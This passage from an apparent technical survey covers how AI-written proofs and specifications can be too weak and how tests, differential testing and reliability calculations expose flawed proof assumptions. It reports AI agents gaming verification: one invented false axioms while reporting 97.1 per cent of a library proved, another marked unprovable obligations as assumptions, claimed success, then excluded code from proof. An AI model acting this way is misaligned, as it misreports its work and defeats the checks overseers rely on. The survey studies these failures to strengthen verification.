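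The researchers then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Let P and Q be the reference's precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ the model's. The verifier must prove two statements:

if P holds, then P′ holds;

if P and Q′ hold, then Q holds.

The first stops the model from excluding inputs that the reference allows, and the second stops it from guaranteeing less about the result than the reference does. In the earlier example, "r ≥ 0" would fail the second because, for [5, 3, 7], r = 0 satisfies it but not the full definition of MaxCorrect.

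The additional reward slightly reduced the number of specifications that passed but greatly improved their quality. On 300 harder programs, 14.0 per cent of the largest model's specifications passed verification and 7.7 per cent were at least as strong as the reference, so almost half of those that passed fell short of the reference. The references are an imperfect standard, because another language model wrote them and no person annotated each example.

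A model has much less room to weaken a claim if people supply the main specification and nobody may change it. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, did this for curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses. They kept the library's guarantees to its callers fixed, and an AI agent wrote the specifications of the internal steps and all the proofs. If the agent made an internal specification too weak, the proof of the fixed guarantee that depended on it would fail.

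This protects the claim being proved but not the assumptions used to prove it. An early version of the system reported that it had proved 97.1 per cent of the library. An audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, all but one of which were false for some inputs, and that five more broke proofs elsewhere. The instructions had forbidden both practices, but no software enforced the ban. Software did enforce a rule against changing the specification, and that rule held throughout. The team added automatic checks for the other rules, and the later system completed the library in 11.4 hours.

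### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Combining these results into one error rate for AI-written proofs could be misleading. The table also includes *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026), which gave language models 303 C functions with descriptions of their intended behaviour and asked for whatever else the verifier VeriFast needed. The models preserved the intended behaviour in over 91 per cent of cases, but most of the proofs failed.

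| Study | What the figure counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vempaty and colleagues, Python | Programs with a postcondition tied to the separate specification | Programs that the verifier accepted | 1.9–2.7% |
| Vempaty and colleagues, Rust | Programs that failed hidden tests | Programs with every component verified | 11.48% and 14.82% |
| Wang and colleagues | Programs that passed verification | Incorrect programs with a valid specification | 4.5–16.9% |
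| Yan and colleagues | Specifications at least as strong as the reference | 300 harder programs | 7.7% |
| Fan and colleagues | Functions that passed verification | Functions submitted to the models | 31.4% |

The Rust figures give the share of verified programs that were wrong. The figures from Wang and colleagues, for C programs, look similar but give the share of wrong programs that passed verification. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing what share of all the programs were wrong, which varies with the model and the set of tasks.

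Fan and colleagues count a high pass rate as a success because they were trying to verify working code, while Wang and colleagues count it as a failure because they gave the models broken code. The studies also differ in the verifier, the number of attempts, and which person or model wrote the specification.

The tasks are all small. The C programs from contests average 33 lines, and the VeriFast programs average 43. Contest problems also come with unusually precise instructions. Requirements in industry are often vaguer, so the rates may not hold for a payment system or an agent's permission filter.

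### Agent-written security software

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a much larger project at the German security company secunet. AI coding agents wrote about 76,000 lines of security software in SPARK, a form of the Ada language designed for verification. A supervisor directed and reviewed the work but wrote none of the code or proofs. The verifier, GNATprove, proved 49,280 obligations, including 5,039 for a component that a person had written. The project also ran 1,600 tests.

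The number of obligations does not measure how much the software is guaranteed to do. Some obligations concern *run-time errors*, such as a number growing too large or a program reading outside an array. Others concern *functional correctness*, which means computing the specified result. A program that returns 0 for every list has no run-time errors, even when 0 is the wrong result.

| Software | What GNATprove proved | Other checks |
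|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 hashing; AES encryption; X25519 key exchange | Functional correctness | Official test cases |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FrodoKEM, designed to resist quantum computers | No run-time errors | Official test cases |
| SSH connections | No run-time errors | Connections to OpenSSH |
| TLS 1.3 connections and a chat program | No run-time errors | Published test cases; connections to OpenSSL and matrix.org |

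Most of the complicated software is in the lower rows. None of the connection protocols has a proof that it follows its standard or keeps messages secret.

FrodoKEM lets two computers agree on a secret key. Part of its code spreads a message over 64 numbers. In the smallest version, the message has 128 bits, so each number carries two. The larger versions have messages of 192 and 256 bits and need three and four bits in each number, but the agent's code always used two.

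GNATprove reported no errors because the two-bit values fit into the available space, every array index was valid, and no proof obligation specified the correct number of bits. The official test cases passed for the smallest version but failed for the larger ones, because they compare the program's output with published answers byte by byte. A developer who tested only the smallest version to save time would have had a complete proof and passing tests for a broken product.

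The fault in SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, was harder to find. After two computers have agreed on a secret K, each derives several encryption keys from it. The standard requires every key to be the hash of four items in this order:

K, H, X, session identifier

H is a hash of the opening messages, and X is a letter that differs for each key. The agent hashed H and X in the wrong order. GNATprove still proved every obligation, because the wrong order does not violate the safety properties it checked. The opening exchange with OpenSSH also succeeded, because it depends on H but not on the derived keys. The first encrypted packet then failed because the two sides had different keys.

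A test that connected the agent's program to a copy of itself would have missed this, because both copies would have derived the same wrong keys. A proof of functional correctness might have missed it too, because if the agent had misread the standard, it could have written the same wrong order into the specification. OpenSSH exposed the fault because other people had written that program from the same standard.

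That independence also matters for the 1,600 tests, many of which the agents generated and Philipp did not audit separately. The agents could weaken the verification too. When one could not prove some obligations, it marked them as assumptions and reported success. After a rule prohibited this, code was excluded from the proof instead.

The report has no count of the faults that escaped every check, so it cannot give a failure rate. It is one company's account of its own project. The claim that AI cut supervision time by a factor of 20 to 40 rests on a single comparison, in which FrodoKEM took six hours of supervision where a junior developer had needed about six weeks. The two faults are better evidence than that estimate, because readers can follow how they passed the proof.

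### A theorem about one sequence of calls

A theorem can also be accurate but cover much less than its readers assume. *Pre-QED* illustrates this with an invented library that reads data from a stream. A program opens the stream, requests some bytes, may request more, and then closes it. If fewer bytes remain than the program requests, the library should return only those, but it mistakenly compares the request with the total length of the stream instead of the number of bytes left.

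Suppose the stream holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 twice. The first request works and moves the position to 40. On the second, only 24 bytes remain, but 40 is less than 64, so the library copies 40 bytes and reads 16 bytes past the end.

The library's fuzzing program opens the stream, reads once and closes it. At the start of a stream, the total length and the number of bytes left are the same, so the mistake has no effect. A verifier can correctly prove that this program never crashes on any input below 64 MB. The proof covers any contents of the stream, but not other orders of calls. Someone who sees "verified" beside the library's name could easily assume it covers both.

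Anthropic and the company Theorem have used this kind of proof on real software in a project called OSS-Verify. The project treats existing fuzzing programs as specifications and has an AI agent prove that they never crash. It covered 239 such programs in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs, some of which fuzzing would probably have missed. But the fuzzing programs call only part of each library. In 29 of the libraries, according to *Pre-QED*, they use an average of 22.1 per cent of the available functions. For cJSON, a library for reading a common data format, the figure is 6.5 per cent.

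*Pre-QED* proposes replacement programs that turn their input into any permitted sequence of calls. They skip calls that would break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream, because a crash after such a call would be the caller's fault. AI agents wrote these programs for the 29 libraries, and the researchers reviewed them. The programs call 89.3 per cent of the functions on average. This figure doesn't measure the order of calls, which depends on how each program is built, since a program can include every function but run them in only one order.

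Nobody has yet proved that the libraries are safe under the new programs. Such a proof is harder because it must cover sequences of calls of any length. For the stream library, it would have to show that the position never passes the end of the data, whatever calls came before. An attempt to prove this would fail on the second read and reveal the mistake. The new programs are already useful, though, because the researchers ran them as ordinary fuzzers and found new bugs.

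## Tests that check what a proof assumes

Once a program has a proof, the most useful tests are those that could show that one of the proof's assumptions is false. The specification may be wrong, the production code may differ from the model in the proof, or something the proof doesn't cover may not behave as assumed.

### Running a postcondition on wrong answers

To test a postcondition, the tester pairs an input with an answer known to be wrong and checks that the postcondition rejects the pair. Unlike an ordinary test, this does not run the program. If the postcondition accepts the pair, a program that gives this wrong answer could pass verification.

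In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,006 programming-contest problems, each with a Rust program, a specification and a Verus proof. Their tool, Post2Exe, turns a postcondition into ordinary Rust code. For example, it turns "No number in the list is larger than r" into a loop over the list.

Most of the wrong answers came from *mutants*, which are deliberately altered versions of a program. A language model wrote five subtly broken versions of each solution, and another tool made small changes such as swapping an operator. The team collected every mutant output that differed from the correct one. If this produced too few, they altered correct outputs directly, for instance by adding 1. The median problem has 2,610 wrong answers.

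Post2Exe could translate 854 of the postconditions, and 60 of those (7.0 per cent) accepted a wrong answer. All 60 belonged to programs with complete proofs, and experts had already reviewed them. One was for the problem of finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or returning [−1, −1] if the number is absent. The postcondition did not rule out positions below −1, so it accepted [−9, −8]. The program never returns such an answer, so no test of the program could have revealed the gap.

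The other 152 postconditions contained statements that Post2Exe could not translate, such as claims about every whole number, which no loop can finish checking. Two experts reviewed each of these and found another 13 that were too weak. They disagreed at first on 21, and 10 of those needed correction.

One disputed problem asks how many large and small burgers would use up a given stock of tomato and cheese slices, with an empty list as the answer if no combination works. The postcondition required that a combination exist if the answer has two numbers, so a program that always returned an empty list would have met it. The corrected version requires that the answer have two numbers exactly when a combination exists.

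Automatic checking was least often possible for hard problems. Post2Exe failed to translate 5.3 per cent of the postconditions for LeetCode's easy problems and 18.0 per cent for its hard ones.

### A specification that needs two opposite repairs

Preconditions can be wrong too, as Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, show with a Java method called changeCase. It swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote this specification for it, and the verifier accepted it:

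precondition: c is between 'A' and 'z';

postcondition: if c is between 'a' and 'z', the result is between 'A' and 'Z'.

Java stores characters as numbers, with capitals from 65 to 90 and lowercase letters from 97 to 122. The precondition is too strong because it excludes '+' (43) and '~' (126), which the method handles correctly. The postcondition lets 'a' become 'B' and allows any result for a capital letter, so it is too weak.

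One test exposes each defect. Running the method on '+' correctly returns '+', but the precondition rejects that input. Pairing 'a' with the wrong answer 'B' shows that the postcondition accepts it. The repair removes the precondition and gives the exact result in every case:

if c is between 'a' and 'z', the result is c − 32;

if c is between 'A' and 'Z', the result is c + 32;

otherwise, the result is c.

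| Input and output | Should the specification accept it? | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| '+' gives '+' | Yes | Precondition rejects the input | Accepts |
| 'a' gives 'A' | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 'a' gives 'B' | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| 'Q' gives '7' | No | Accepts | Rejects |

Spec-Harness automates these tests. It replaces the method's body with a stub that fixes one input and one output. The verifier then tries to prove that the specification accepts the pair and, separately, that it rejects the pair. Only a successful proof counts, so a timeout is not mistaken for a defect. The tool gives separate scores for preconditions and postconditions that are too strong or too weak, so a developer or coding agent can see what to change.

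Misu and colleagues scored 14,934 specifications that a verifier had accepted. Most came from language models, and the rest from two older tools. Only 35.6 per cent scored at least 0.75 both for accepting correct outputs and for rejecting wrong ones. The score is a rough guide, since it matched two doctoral students' overall verdict on 67 of the 100 specifications they judged.

The scores also helped coding agents. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote an adequate specification for 60 per cent of tasks on one benchmark without the scores, and for 75 per cent when it could see them while it worked. On a second benchmark, its share rose from 25 to 41 per cent. Adequacy was measured on tests Codex had not seen. Claude Code gained less on the second benchmark, from 23 to 28 per cent, and the share of tasks on which its specification passed verification fell from 68 to 45 per cent. Stronger claims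 are harder to prove, and each agent had only ten tool calls per task.

### Test assertions that the verifier must prove

In Dafny, a developer can write a test that the verifier checks without running any code. The test calls a method and asserts what the result should be. The verifier must prove the assertion from the method's specification, not its body, so the proof fails if the postcondition is too weak to imply the expected answer.

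Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, tried this on 110 small programs. One of them searches a list for a value x and returns a position where x occurs, or −1 if it is absent. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition with two parts:

if the result is −1, x is not in the list;

if the result is at least 0, it is a position in the list that holds x.

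The program's body passed verification. But a test searches [3, 2, 1, 3] for 2 and asserts that the result is 1. The verifier could not prove this, because the postcondition also allows −7. Requiring the result to be at least −1 fixed the problem.

Another attempt at the postcondition was too strong. It required the *first* position of x, while the written requirement allows any position. The body returns the first position, so the proof succeeded and the ordinary tests passed. A *negative test*, a claim that the verifier should fail to prove, exposes the problem. Under the written requirement, searching the same list for 3 may return 0 or 3, so the verifier should fail to prove that the result is 0, but with the stronger postcondition it succeeded.

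Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced specifications and proofs that passed for 108 of the 110 programs. Faria and colleagues compared the specifications for all 110 with expert versions and found 106 equivalent. Of the other four, three had preconditions that were too weak and one had a postcondition that was too strong. Negative tests caught all four errors, and Claude then corrected them.

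The tests were seldom the only check that caught a bad specification. Of 165 failed attempts by Claude that the researchers examined, seven had a verified body and failed only on the tests. Without the tests, the verifier would have reported success on those seven.

Such tests take some work because the verifier often needs hints. To prove that a method must classify 10 as not prime, it may first need the hint that 10 is divisible by 2. Proving a test claim also gives no evidence about the compiler or the machine, because no code runs, whereas running the same test as ordinary code does give such evidence.

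### Mutation testing and vacuous proofs

*Mutation testing* normally measures a set of tests by how many mutants fail them. It can measure a specification the same way, with the verifier checking each mutant against it. If a mutant behaves differently from the original but still passes, the specification does not rule out that difference.

Misu and colleagues report results for this method on 33 mutants of changeCase. The original specification rejected 12. A specification giving the exact result for every branch rejected 31, the most possible, because the other two mutants behave exactly like the original program. Three mutants failed verification even with an empty specification, but only because the verifier could not complete a range check in the altered code.

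The count is a reasonable way to rank specifications, but it doesn't show how to repair a bad one. Removing the faulty precondition raised the count from 12 to 13, and the extra rejection was another failed range check. In a sample of 55 specifications, only 27 per cent of the rejections came from a postcondition that ruled out the mutant's behaviour. The rest were timeouts and other failures. Even so, the count correlated better with human ratings of completeness on that sample (0.72) than Spec-Harness's own score did (0.45).

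Mutants can also test assertions placed inside a program. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) had three coding models add assertions to correct programs. The best model's assertions scored 0.63 for holding on correct runs but only 0.26 for rejecting mutants. An assertion such as "the list's length is at least 0" always holds, so it can't reject a mutant.

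A vacuous proof caused by an impossible precondition is easier to detect, because the test needs only one input that the program is meant to handle. If the precondition rejects that input, something is wrong. In the study of Java specifications, Houdini, one of the older tools, had the highest pass rate, 94.2 per cent on one benchmark. But in 90.7 per cent of its accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input. Houdini starts with many candidate statements and deletes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate.

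Hardware engineers met this problem in the 1990s. A chip that never sends a request satisfies the rule "every request is eventually acknowledged". Beer and colleagues at IBM automated a check for such cases, which replaces part of a rule and verifies the chip against the changed rule. If the chip still passes when "is eventually acknowledged" becomes "false", it never sends a request and the original proof was vacuous. Later work on coverage in model checking uses what is in effect mutation testing, changing the design instead of the rule to find the parts that can change without making any proved rule fail.

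### Comparing Cedar's model with its production code

The Cedar team checks its Rust engine against its Lean model by *differential testing*. Disselkoen and colleagues describe the steps:

1. A generator invents a data format, which lists the kinds of user, action and resource and the fields each one has.
2. It creates users and resources that fit the format.
3. It writes a rule and a request that refer to them.
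4. The Lean model and the Rust engine each evaluate the rule and the request.
5. If their answers differ, developers investigate and correct whichever is wrong.

The fuzzer also tracks which parts of the Rust code have run and favours inputs that reach new parts. The team keeps a small set of inputs to rerun whenever the code changes.

Suppose an engine wrongly treated a missing age as 0. Under the rule "permit if age is at least 18", it would deny a request from a user with no age. The model would also deny the request, because Cedar ignores a rule that ends in an error, so comparing the two results would not reveal the fault. The rule "permit if age is below 18" would reveal it, because the engine would permit the request and the model would deny it. Such a fault appears only with the right combination of rule and data, which is one reason to generate millions of inputs.

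By 2024 the team had found 25 bugs in all:

| Method | What it checked | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling and proof in Lean | The validator, which checks rules before use | 4 |
| Differential testing | The Rust authorizer against its model | 6 |
| Differential testing | The Rust validator against its model | 4 |
| Property tests on the Rust code | A rule printed as text and read back is unchanged | 6 |
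| Property tests on the Rust code | A rule that is also reformatted is unchanged | 2 |
| Property tests on the Rust code | Rules that pass the validator never cause type errors | 3 |
| Random bytes | The parser does not crash | 0 |

Testing found 21 bugs and proof found four, but these counts don't show that testing is the better method. Eight of the 21 came from tests of the parser and formatter, which had no model to prove anything about. Ten came from comparisons with the Lean model, so the work on the model helped find them too. Proof also found a validator definition that might never finish, a bug the team thinks testing would have had trouble detecting.

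Differential testing cannot expose a fault that both versions share. It does not flag Cedar for skipping a "forbid" rule that ends in an error, because the model and the engine both do so by design. The tests also start from a finished request, so they do not cover the step in AgentCore where the gateway turns an AI agent's tool call into a request for Cedar to check.

The result also depends on how often the generator produces each kind of input. Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026), in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing*, describe a generator that returns 0 half the time and otherwise generates another number and adds 1. It produces n with probability:

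1/2ⁿ⁺¹

A developer could prove that the generator can produce every whole number, but its chance of producing a number above 30 is 1/2³¹, or about one in two billion. A million tests would almost certainly miss a fault that appears only with a larger number, such as the Verdi crash, which required a server to be about 200 requests behind. Ng and colleagues built a Lean library, Basalt, for proving how often a generator produces particular inputs, and used it for generators that test Cedar.

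Many passing tests can cover only a small part of a system. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) report on their company's tool, which translates Rust programs into Lean and has AI agents prove them correct. The translations gave the same output as the Rust programs on all 19,555 test cases, but those cases came from only 105 of the 1,007 programs.

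### Tests at the verification boundary

Proofs usually don't cover the parser. Fuzzing Cedar's parser with random bytes found no bugs, while a round-trip test found six. Random bytes rarely resemble a rule, and a fuzzer that checks only for crashes cannot detect when the parser misreads one. The round-trip test prints a valid rule as text, parses that text and checks that the result matches the original rule. It misses any mistake that the printer and the parser both make.

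Tests of a wrapper that enforces a precondition need inputs just outside the permitted range. For the remainder routine described earlier, the first such input is 6,658. The test must check that the wrapper refuses this number. The unprotected routine happens to return the correct remainder for it, so a test that checked only the remainder would pass even if the wrapper failed to refuse the input.

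*Fault injection* makes a call fail on purpose. In Verdi, it made the operating system refuse to open a file that existed. Many tools inject only a crash or an error code, and two studies suggest that real bugs often behave differently. In *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, Natella, Winter and colleagues put more than 10,000 bugs into components of ten C and C++ programs and recorded the data the components passed back. The data was wrong in 31.8 per cent of all runs, and in 55.6 per cent of the runs where the bug had any effect. The component often gave no sign of an error. Most of the wrong values were close to the right ones, and the corruption could extend over several megabytes.

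*An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors* (Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study of three libraries, found that when a faulty library returned an error code, it had almost always corrupted data as well. A test that injects only the error code is therefore too easy, because a program that handles the code correctly may still carry on with damaged data when a real fault occurs. Both studies used C and C++, where a bug can overwrite unrelated memory. Memory-safe languages largely prevent such overwriting, but they don't stop a library from returning a slightly wrong value.

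If the encoder in the filter that screens requests by score crashes or reports an error, a well-designed gateway blocks the request. But suppose a bug changes the vector for a harmful request from (3, 4) to (2, 4). The score falls from the correct 0.6 to about 0.45, so the filter permits the request. No error-handling code runs, because nothing has reported an error. A tester who injects this fault cannot expect the filter to detect it, but can check whether something else limits the harm, such as a separate permission check on the action that the request leads to.

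Platform tests should run the same inputs on every supported processor. They should also force each version of a routine to run, because the fallback code in libcrux never ran on machines with the faster instruction. For a neural network, the tests should also vary the software library and the batch size.

Independent implementations can expose a misreading of a standard, as OpenSSH did with the wrongly ordered keys and the official test cases did with FrodoKEM. But they must actually be independent; two neural network verifiers made the same mistake because they shared a library.

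| Assumption | Test that could refute it | Fault the test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The postcondition excludes wrong results | Run it on answers known to be wrong | A wrong answer of a kind nobody generated |
| The specification matches the requirement | Claims the verifier must prove, and others it must fail to prove | A case that the test's author also overlooked |
| The precondition admits the inputs it should | Check it against valid inputs | A valid input missing from the tests |
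| The production code behaves like the model | Differential testing | A mistake in both, or one that needs a rare input |
| The parser reads text correctly | Print a rule and read it back | A mistake that the printer and parser share |
| Callers respect the precondition | Send the wrapper inputs just outside the range | A caller that bypasses the wrapper |
| Outside calls fail only in expected ways | Inject errors, delays and slightly wrong data | Several faults at once |
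| The compiler and hardware preserve the program's behaviour | Run the same inputs on every platform | A later compiler, chip or setting |
| The developers understood the standard | Connect to an independent implementation | A misreading that both teams made |

### Who should write the tests

Whoever writes a specification is badly placed to test it. The refund rule from AWS, for example, was written as "amount < 500", although the requirement was "$500 or less". A writer who believes the limit excludes $500 might test for approval at $499 and refusal at $500, and both tests would pass. Someone who had read only the requirement would expect approval at $500, and that test would fail.

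In the Dafny study, the tests came with the programs and language models wrote the specifications afterwards, so a model could not change the expected answers to match its own mistakes. Xie and colleagues took their correct answers from programs that the contest sites' judges had accepted. Spec-Harness takes its correct answers from a reference program. This works if the program is right, but if it has a bug, the buggy output counts as correct and a specification that excludes it is penalised.

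The risk is greater when one language model writes the specification, the program and the tests. If it misreads the requirement, all three can agree on the same mistake. A second author, either a person or another model, should write tests from the requirement without seeing the specification, though ambiguous wording may mislead that author too. Published test cases and examples from users also help because they existed before the code.

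### What the tests cost and where fewer will do

Proofs of small programs have become cheap. Serbanuta and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 contest problems in about 35 hours for $1,792, with a median cost of $1.20 per proof. Checking the specifications was harder to automate. The team had restated each specification in a form its tool could use, but the benchmark's tests could validate only 658 of the restatements. For 169 others, the tests did not finish. An AI agent reviewed all of those 169, but only samples from most of the rest. It found no errors, but its review is weaker evidence than a proof. Xie and colleagues needed about seven minutes of expert review per problem, and that time does not fall when models get better at proving theorems.

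Cedar's Lean model had 1,673 lines and its proofs had 5,714. The Rust production code had 15,693 lines, with 20,458 lines of tests. The team also fuzzes each target for six hours a day on four virtual processors. The team chose six hours arbitrarily, but the tests reach little or no new code by the end of a run.

The proofs made some tests unnecessary. The Cedar team wrote no unit tests for the Lean model because it could prove the properties that those tests would have checked only on sample inputs. It kept the tests of the Rust code.

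A proof covers the remainder routine for every input below 6,658, so testing another hundred inputs from that range would show almost nothing new about the algorithm. A few tests on each platform are still worthwhile because they could reveal a compiler fault or a mismatch with the model. The time saved is better used to test the number 6,658 itself, code that runs only on some processors, and calls that fail.

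A proof can replace a program's tests only where the specification determines the result. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and the proof shows only that its result is at least 0. That proof does not justify dropping the test that expects 7 for [5, 3, 7]. Developers should test the specification before they cut the program's tests.

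## Calculating and arguing from proofs and tests together

### What failure-free tests show

When a component has passed every test, a tester can calculate how high its failure rate could still be. Suppose it fails on a share r of the inputs that occur in service. The probability that n independent tests from the operational profile all pass is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound on r is the value at which this probability falls to 0.05. If the failure rate were higher, at least one trial would probably have failed. For large n the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, adds that the rule for what counts as a pass must stay fixed during the trials.

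A single best estimate needs a *prior*, which is how likely each failure rate seemed before testing. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and after n passes with no failures, the mean failure rate is 1/(n + 2). This prior is too pessimistic for most competently written software, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Mean with a uniform prior |
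|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.003% |

A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the same bound takes about 47,000. Fixing the fault also creates a new program, and strictly speaking the old passes do not count for it.

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider random testing feasible down to about 1 failure in 10,000. Aviation requires much greater reliability. A fleet of 100 aircraft may fly about 10 million hours over its lifetime. If there are 100 possible catastrophic failures and none should happen in those hours, each must occur less than about once in a billion hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

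Littlewood and Rushby add that the tester must be able to tell reliably whether a result is right. The bound also does not hold against an attacker, who can choose a rare input such as lean-zip's 156-byte ZIP file.

### A combined estimate

A proof changes the calculation because it treats inputs unequally. Take a filter on an AI agent's tool calls, with a proof that covers every request containing all the expected fields. In service, some requests lack a field and go to error-handling code that nobody proved. The expected failure rate is:

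p·f + (1 − p)·q·g

Here p is the share of requests outside the proof's conditions, and f is the failure rate on them. The remaining requests, a share of 1 − p, meet the conditions and can fail only if the proof's claim is false of the deployed filter. The claim is false with probability q, and g is the failure rate on these requests if it is false.

"The proof's claim" has to mean that the deployed filter never fails on a request that meets the conditions, which is a stronger claim than the theorem itself. A weak specification, a bug in the verifier or a compiler fault can each make it false. Littlewood and Rushby draw the same distinction. They define a "perfect" program as one that never fails in service, and explain that a valid proof is evidence of perfection but not the same thing.

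Suppose p = 0.02 and q = 0.01. All tests pass, and f and g come from uniform priors.

| Tests outside the conditions | Tests inside | p·f | (1 − p)·q·g | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10,000 | 0.000099 | 0.000001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.001667 | 0.000001 | 1 in 600 |
| 6,000 | 4,200 | 0.000003 | 0.000002 | 1 in 177,000 |

Cutting the outside tests from 200 to 10 raises the estimate by a factor of about 17, although the proof is unchanged. Even with 200 tests, requests that lack a field account for 99 per cent of the expected failures, though they are only 2 per cent of traffic.

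The first row is roughly what a tester would get by drawing 10,200 requests at random, since 2 per cent of them would lack a field. Ignoring the proof and treating all 10,200 passes as one sample would give a mean of 1 in 10,202, which is almost the same. The proof adds next to nothing to the estimate because it already covered nearly all the requests tested.

The third row also has 10,200 tests, but most of them are outside the conditions, and the estimate improves almost 18-fold. This allocation makes sense only because of the proof. Without the proof, q would be 1, and the same allocation would give an estimate of about 1 in 4,200.

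The estimate also depends on p, which has to come from service records. If 5 per cent of requests lack a field instead of 2, the estimate in the first row becomes 2.5 times worse. A long-run average can also hide a more serious problem, an outage of the service that supplies the field. During the outage, every request may lack the field, which would make p equal to 1 and the failure rate equal to f.

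Nobody can find q by counting events. Littlewood and Rushby think values from 0.01 to 0.0001 are credible for simple software that people have analysed thoroughly. They use 0.01 in their own example because nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. Raising q to 0.1 adds only 9 per cent to the total in the first row, but in the third row it raises the estimate from 1 in 177,000 to about 1 in 38,000. A team that moves its tests away from the proved region is relying on the proof, so it should examine the specification more closely.

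### Should passed tests reduce q?

The calculation left q at 0.01 even after 10,000 passes inside the proof's conditions, although those passes are evidence that the claim is true. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the claim would cause failures if it were false. If it would cause one failure in every 100 requests, 10,000 passes practically rule out that the claim is false. If it would cause one in a billion, the tests would almost certainly pass anyway, so the passes are almost no evidence. An assessor seldom knows which failure rate applies.

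*Conservative Bayesian inference* handles this kind of ignorance. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues use Bayesian reasoning to examine how failure-free operation changes the probability that a program is perfect.

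The filter shows how the method works. Suppose the assessor will commit to a 0.99 probability that the claim is true and to nothing else. If it is false, let the failure rate inside the conditions be x. After n passes, the expected failure rate there is:

q·x·(1 − x)ⁿ ÷ ((1 − q) + q·(1 − x)ⁿ)

The product x(1 − x)ⁿ is small when x is large, because the tests would have caught the fault, and small when x is tiny, because the fault hardly ever causes a failure. It peaks near x = 1/n, at about 0.37/n. So whatever x is, the expected failure rate cannot exceed about:

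0.37·q ÷ ((1 − q)·n)

With q = 0.01 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.4 in a million. The simpler calculation gave 1 in a million, so leaving q unchanged was a safe simplification, provided 0.01 was a defensible starting value.

The requests that lack a field have no such protection, because nobody has given a probability that the filter never fails on them. Under the least favourable prior, f could therefore take almost any value, and the figure of 1/(n + 2) depends on the uniform prior.

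### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

Engineers have a stronger way to combine a test result with a proof when they can build two machines. The Sizewell B nuclear power station has two systems, either of which can shut down the reactor alone. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 *demands*, the occasions when the reactor needs shutting down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

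If both systems were complicated, multiplying their failure rates would be a mistake. Experiments have shown that separately developed programs cannot be assumed to fail independently, partly because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of demands are hard, and each system fails on a tenth of those, independently of the other, and on no others. Each then fails on 1 in 1,000 demands overall. If their failures were independent across all demands, both would fail on 1 in a million, but here both fail on 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

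Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem when one of the two channels is simple enough to be "possibly perfect". Let channel A fail on a share pA of demands, and let pB be the probability that channel B is imperfect. The pair's failure rate is then at most:

pA × pB

If B is perfect, the pair never fails. If B is imperfect, the argument assumes the worst case, in which B fails whenever A does. For someone who already knows pA, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail on the next demand. Perfection is a property of B as a whole and does not vary between demands, so hard demands are no longer a problem.

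In practice nobody knows pA or pB exactly, and doubts about them can go together. If A fails a test, an assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, in which case B may be wrong too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for flaws common to both channels and assume that such a flaw makes the pair fail every time:

C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

PA and PB are now the assessors' estimates for the case without a common flaw. With C = 10⁻⁵, PA = 10⁻³ and PB = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving the channels soon stops reducing this total much. If PA and PB both fell to 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. British assessors commonly reject any claim below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, which in effect sets a minimum value for C.

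Littlewood and Povyakalo do not use C in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. They multiply the claims and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85 per cent confident that the pair fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands. The rule holds however the doubts are related, but it leaves a 15 per cent chance that the figure is wrong and does not indicate how wrong it might be.

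### Why the product does not carry over to one component

The same product does not give the failure rate of a single program. It works for two channels because A is a different machine from B, so A's failure rate stays the same whether or not B is perfect. In a single program, the proof and the tests concern the same code. Suppose the failure rate estimated from tests is 1 in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the proof is misleading. Multiplying them gives 1 in 100,000. But if testers have seen failures at a rate of 1 in 1,000 inside the proof's conditions, the proof's claim is false, q is 1, and the failure rate is still 1 in 1,000.

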